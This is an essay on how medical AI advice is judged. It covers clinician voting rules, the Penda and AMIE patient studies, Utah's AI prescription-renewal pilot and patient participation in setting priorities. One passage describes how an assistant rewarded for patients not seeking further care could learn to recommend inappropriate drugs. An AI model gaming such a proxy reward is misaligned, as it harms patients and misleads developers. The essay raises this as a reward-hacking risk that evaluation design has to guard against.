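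A more modest standard would exclude a reply only if it is false, or if no reasonable set of priorities would make its advice the best available. It would allow both advice to take the drug and advice to go without it. Reply D is worse than A at any ratio, so the standard seems to exclude it, but the table leaves out her knee pain. If ibuprofen is the only thing that lets her climb the stairs, and safer painkillers have failed, she might knowingly accept five more bleeds per hundred. Clinicians would then have to decide whether that is a reasonable priority or a dangerous mistake. Their training helps them estimate the risk of bleeding, but not how much climbing the stairs matters to her.

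Even when clinicians agree on the threshold for an unsafe reply, they need a voting rule to decide which replies cross it. In the earlier NOHARM example, three physicians each independently recognised a real danger 80% of the time. Suppose each also mistakes a safe reply for an unsafe one 10% of the time.

| Exclude the reply if | Unsafe replies excluded | Safe replies wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
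| Any one clinician objects | 99% | 27% |
| At least two object | 90% | 3% |
| All three object | 51% | 0.1% |

For advice on a possible heart attack, a developer might accept losing a quarter of the safe replies to catch nearly all the unsafe ones. For the blood thinner, the same rule would often remove a sound option because one clinician is unusually afraid of bleeding. So the voting rule should vary with how badly a mistake would harm the patient, and people who live with the condition should help set it. The developer should also keep the excluded replies, with each clinician's reason, so that a patient or another doctor can challenge an exclusion that came from a disagreement about values.

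## Who should have the final say, and whether outcomes can settle it

Voting rules and safety limits still depend on people's opinions of a reply. A developer could try to avoid relying on those opinions by measuring what happens to patients. By that standard, Reply A is better than Reply C if its readers go on to have fewer strokes and bleeds, whatever the ten clinicians thought of it.

Outcomes can expose mistakes that every rater shares. Paediatricians agreed about peanuts, but a trial showed they were wrong. Outcomes also depend on what people do with an answer, and the experiment by Bean and colleagues showed how much can go wrong then. But few researchers have tested medical AI on real patients, and in the best of these tests the outcome usually still involves a clinician's judgment.

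### Three tests with real patients

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns, see most patients without a doctor. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to review their notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal but can ignore the advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

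Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by 108 physicians whom OpenAI selected, 29 of them from Kenya. These physicians read the notes from a random sample of visits and never met the patients. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Such noisy ratings can still reveal a real difference across thousands of visits, but they are unreliable for judging a single visit.

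Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, though only about 39% answered. Among those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet nearly all the patients who answered felt better. Common illnesses usually pass whatever the clinician does. A developer who counted recoveries would therefore miss most of the problems the physicians found, such as needless antibiotics, though some of those problems may not have affected anyone's health.

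Patients' later behavior was no better as a guide. Patients who had received a drug that a physician judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). An assistant rewarded when patients don't seek care elsewhere could learn to recommend inappropriate drugs.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the tool in Penda's clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and dying, but also a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided whether each reported event counted,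 with a third settling disagreements.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

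The same six physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. A developer who had collected only these ratings would have considered the tool a success. Yet the researchers found no difference in correct antibiotic use, treatment of high blood pressure or patients' satisfaction. The physicians may have been rewarding fuller notes, or the plans may really have been better and the trial too small and too short to show it.

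*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental Google system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. At a Boston clinic, 98 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients, and its first suggestion matched it for 55.

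Three internists set that final diagnosis by reading each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test had confirmed it. The internists didn't see AMIE's suggestions, but the patients' own doctors had received them before the appointment. Doctors who had read the material and answered the survey thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of cases. So AMIE may have influenced some of the records that the researchers then used to check it. The study had no comparison group, and it didn't test whether patients recovered sooner.

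| Study | Main result | Whose judgment is inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 13% fewer treatment errors | Physicians chosen by OpenAI, reading notes |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure in 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without | Kenyan family physicians, deciding which events counted |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Final diagnosis on AMIE's list in 90% of cases | Three internists, reading records |

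### Harms that are rare, late or left off the list

Even deaths and strokes, which need little interpretation, are hard to use as a test because they are rare. If a harm occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 100 chats without a safety stop are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 100. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, a developer would need about 30,000 conversations without a case.

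Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Delay is an equally serious problem. The invented figures for the 72-year-old cover five years, and few developers would keep a model in service that long to find out whether its advice about blood thinners was good. Both Penda studies tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with several newer models by the time the trial appeared in 2026. The patient's outcome would also be a poor training signal, because she could follow excellent advice and still have a bleed.

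Larger and longer trials would ease these problems, but someone would still have to choose what to count. In the Penda trial, a return visit for an unresolved cough and a death each counted as one treatment failure. This was practical because only six patients died, but few patients would think the two equally bad. Even a perfect trial of the blood thinner couldn't show how heavily to weigh a bleed against a stroke for the 72-year-old.

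Medical researchers have responded with the core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure. The groups that write these lists commonly use a Delphi survey, and under minimum standards published in 2017, patients or their representatives should take part. In rheumatoid arthritis, the list that researchers agreed on in the 1990s included swollen joints, pain and disability but not fatigue, even though specialists had treated such patients for decades. When patients joined the researchers' international conference in 2002, they said that fatigue was among the worst parts of the disease, and the researchers later recommended measuring it in every trial.

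A developer testing an assistant on a condition that has such a list could start from it. But these lists establish what researchers should measure, not how much each outcome should weigh against the others. A core outcome set would ensure that a trial reported both strokes and bleeds, but it would not solve the 72-year-old's problem.

### Utah's test for letting an AI prescribe

If outcomes can't replace judgment, someone needs the authority to decide whose judgment counts. Several parties claimed that authority in Utah in 2026. In January the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. State and federal law don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't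 plan to intervene.

Oversight loosens in three phases. At first, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Next, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. Finally, physicians check only a random sample. The first phase covers 250 renewals in each drug class and the random sample is about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

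Utah judges the pilot largely by how often the AI and physicians agree. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure means little unless we also know how often physicians refuse renewals. Suppose they would renew 97 of every 100 requests. A program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and miss all three patients who needed a doctor. How many of those three the AI catches matters most. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sensibly calls for separate agreement rates on approvals and denials. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be consistent with a true serious-error rate of up to about 1.2%.

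Agreement with physicians is also a limited goal. If doctors tend to renew a drug that a patient no longer needs, an AI that does the same will still score well on agreement. And a reviewer who sees that the AI has already approved a renewal may look less carefully for reasons to refuse it.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it was running. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it, and the state refused the next day. In October the state added three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). In the acne pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce,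 *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician can confirm that a cream is safe for a patient's skin, but the patient has to decide whether clearer skin is worth weeks of peeling.

### Who can claim the right to decide

Doctors' claim to the final say rests on competence. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill calls for a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". A doctor who has seen that happen will spot dangers that a software company or a civil servant would miss. Doctors can also lose their licences for bad decisions, which gives them a reason to be careful.

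The board compared the AI with a careful reassessment, but some patients may instead get a hurried signature or run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment. Whether easier access is worth a slightly higher risk of a missed interaction is partly a question of values, on which medical training carries no special weight. The board was also defending work that the law reserves for its profession, so although its members may be right about the danger, the state had reason to want evidence from others too.

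Patients have the simplest claim because they live with the result, but they have had little part in the Utah dispute. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) lists medical specialists, public health experts and regulators among those the state consults about health pilots, but not patients. Users do get some protection. They must be told that they are dealing with an AI before it handles their request, and they can ask for a human review and complain to the state.

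Giving patients the final say is a problem because no one patient can speak for the rest. The 72-year-old can decide about her own drug, but a panel member with the same condition might accept five times as many bleeds as she would. Patients with the time and health to serve on a panel may also differ from those who are too ill or too busy. Other people should have a say too when a treatment can harm them, as antibiotics can by breeding resistance, and so should the taxpayers who fund the care. The public therefore needs representatives beyond a patient group.

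Developers can argue that they should have the final say because they control the model. Only they can change it immediately if it starts giving dangerous advice, and only they can see what millions of people ask it. Utah's agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring its system, and it would be odd to hold a company responsible for decisions it had no power to make. But Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, so it could earn less from a cautious system that sends more people to a doctor. Utah's agreement also mentions the company's in-house physicians. If they do the reviewing, the agreement rates used to loosen oversight of the company come partly from its own employees.

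Regulators and courts answer to the public, at least in principle, and they have powers the others lack. Utah's legislature created the AI office in 2024 and will receive its findings. The office can demand monthly reports and end the pilot at any time. That authority is less useful if officials don't know what to look for, and in medicine they depend on the same clinicians whose claims they are supposed to judge. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that under designs like Utah's, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Officials who see only a sample may be late to learn of a rare harm.

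Courts are more independent. The pilot leaves injured patients free to sue, and in *Montgomery* the UK Supreme Court ruled that the medical profession does not set the standard for disclosing risks. But a court usually acts only after someone has been hurt and has the means to bring a case, and the case can take years. Mrs Montgomery won hers 15 years after her son was injured at birth.

### Fair procedures and seats at the table

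Each of these claims is strong enough to justify a part in the decision, and none is strong enough to justify all of it. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments. People disagreed about which refusals were fair, and no accepted principle could settle it. Daniels and Sabin proposed asking instead whether the procedure was fair, an approach they called accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions:

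1. The decision-maker publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker revises it when new evidence or arguments justify that.
4. Someone enforces the first three conditions.

Utah does fairly well on the fourth condition because the state can cancel the pilot. It did badly on the first because it let the medical board find out about the pilot only after launch. In its reply, the state criticized the board for writing its letter outside a public meeting. That criticism about openness is fair, but it also applies to the launch. For the blood-thinner question, a developer could meet the first condition by publishing its safety limit and the reason for it, and the third by letting a cardiologist or a patient challenge the limit.

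Critics point out that "fair-minded" is vague, and that a committee can follow all four conditions and still decide badly. Daniels and Sabin also didn't require the committee to include patients or members of the public, so a panel of doctors could publish excellent reasons for a rule that no patient had helped to write.

In 2002, NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, began convening a Citizens Council of about 30 members of the public. They met for several days at a time, heard from experts and debated questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should affect which treatments the service pays for. They didn't rule on particular drugs. A similar council would suit questions that AI developers now answer privately, such as how much added antibiotic resistance to accept in order to shorten a sore throat. But the Citizens Council could only advise. In 2006 most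 members thought the service should sometimes spend extra to save a person in immediate danger of death, and NICE declined to adopt that as a separate rule. It explained its decision by citing the needs of other patients, who can't be identified in advance.

Guideline panels go further and give patients seats. NICE's guideline committees have at least two lay members. The best evidence that this makes a difference comes from a 2014 randomised trial by Boivin and colleagues, in which 172 patients and professionals in six Quebec communities helped set priorities for chronic disease care. Professionals deciding alone concentrated on the technical management of each disease, while groups that included patients gave more priority to access to primary care, support for self-care and patients' say in decisions. Including patients made the process cost 17% more and take 10% longer.

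In a 2018 study, Armstrong and colleagues compared two groups that planned the same guideline about brain scans for suspected dementia, one with patient members and one without. The patients influenced the guideline's scope and the outcomes it would consider. The study compared only two groups, but its findings fit the Quebec result and the example of fatigue in arthritis. Patient members seem to change what a panel discusses and measures. Researchers know much less about whether they change the final recommendations or improve other patients' health.

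A minority with seats on a panel can still lose every vote. *Reconciling patient and provider priorities for improving the care* (McKenzie, Potestio and colleagues, 2017) describes a Canadian panel on intensive care that tried to prevent this. Its three care providers, three managers and three relatives of former patients had to agree on five priorities from a list of 28, of which 19 came from patients and families and 9 from providers and managers. If all three members of any group chose a priority, it went forward for further discussion regardless of how the other six had voted, but the group couldn't force the others to adopt it.

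Vote-splitting could also have pushed the relatives' concerns down the ranking, because four of the families' priorities, including timely updates and being part of the care team, were very similar. The panel merged them into "family presence and effective communication", which eight of the nine members then chose. Near-identical options can distort a reward model's ranking too, but people discussing the options together can notice the problem and fix it.

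The panel also dropped discussions of prognosis. Members thought these discussions were important but doubted that anyone could measure or improve them. A developer writing a rubric faces the same temptation to keep only the criteria that a grader model can check. The study had no comparison panel without relatives, so we can't tell how much the relatives changed the final five. The health system's own critical care network nominated all nine members and may not have picked its angriest critics.

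The rule would be easy to apply to rubrics. Three people with atrial fibrillation, three clinicians and three members of the public could each choose criteria for replies about blood thinners. If all three patients wanted replies to mention nosebleeds and bruising, the clinicians would have to discuss it rather than simply outvote them. Herman and colleagues found that experts barely changed their ratings after seeing a survey of patients' preferences, but patients who take part in the discussion can at least ask experts for their reasons.

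### What developers reveal about their raters

None of these procedures works if outsiders can't find out who is judging now. OpenAI publishes the number of physicians in its programme and the countries they come from, and Korom and colleagues report that most of the 108 who rated Penda's visits were family doctors, emergency doctors, internists, paediatricians or general practitioners. These details are useful, but they cover only physicians, not patients, and they don't show how the raters weighed one harm against another.

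Brodeur and colleagues disclose more than most researchers do, and only because of this can readers weigh the raters' ties to the study. They give the initials of the eight physicians who rated AMIE's conversations and plans, and all eight match names on the paper's author list. One of the three internists who set the final diagnoses lists Google Research among his affiliations. The raters didn't know which plans were AMIE's and guessed right only 59% of the time, so these ties may not have affected the comparison with doctors.

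A model's values can come from its instructions as well as its raters. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024), Yu, Healey and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short boy who might receive growth hormone. It argued for the treatment when asked to act as the boy's specialist and against it when asked to act for the insurer. The boy's measurements were the same both times, so changing one line of instructions, which a patient might never see, reversed the advice. Isaac Kohane, a co-author, has since backed a Human Values Project, which aims to measure how models decide such cases and compare their choices with people's.

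Measuring this would give the people affected something definite to dispute, though it can't determine which values a model ought to have. A developer could ask its assistant about a woman who hasn't stated a preference and a drug that prevents 6 strokes per hundred people, then raise the number of extra bleeds the drug causes until the advice changes. If the assistant keeps recommending the drug until there are 9 extra bleeds per hundred, it is treating a bleed as two-thirds as bad as a stroke. The developer could publish that ratio with each new model, and a patient panel that thought it too low could challenge it before the model was released.
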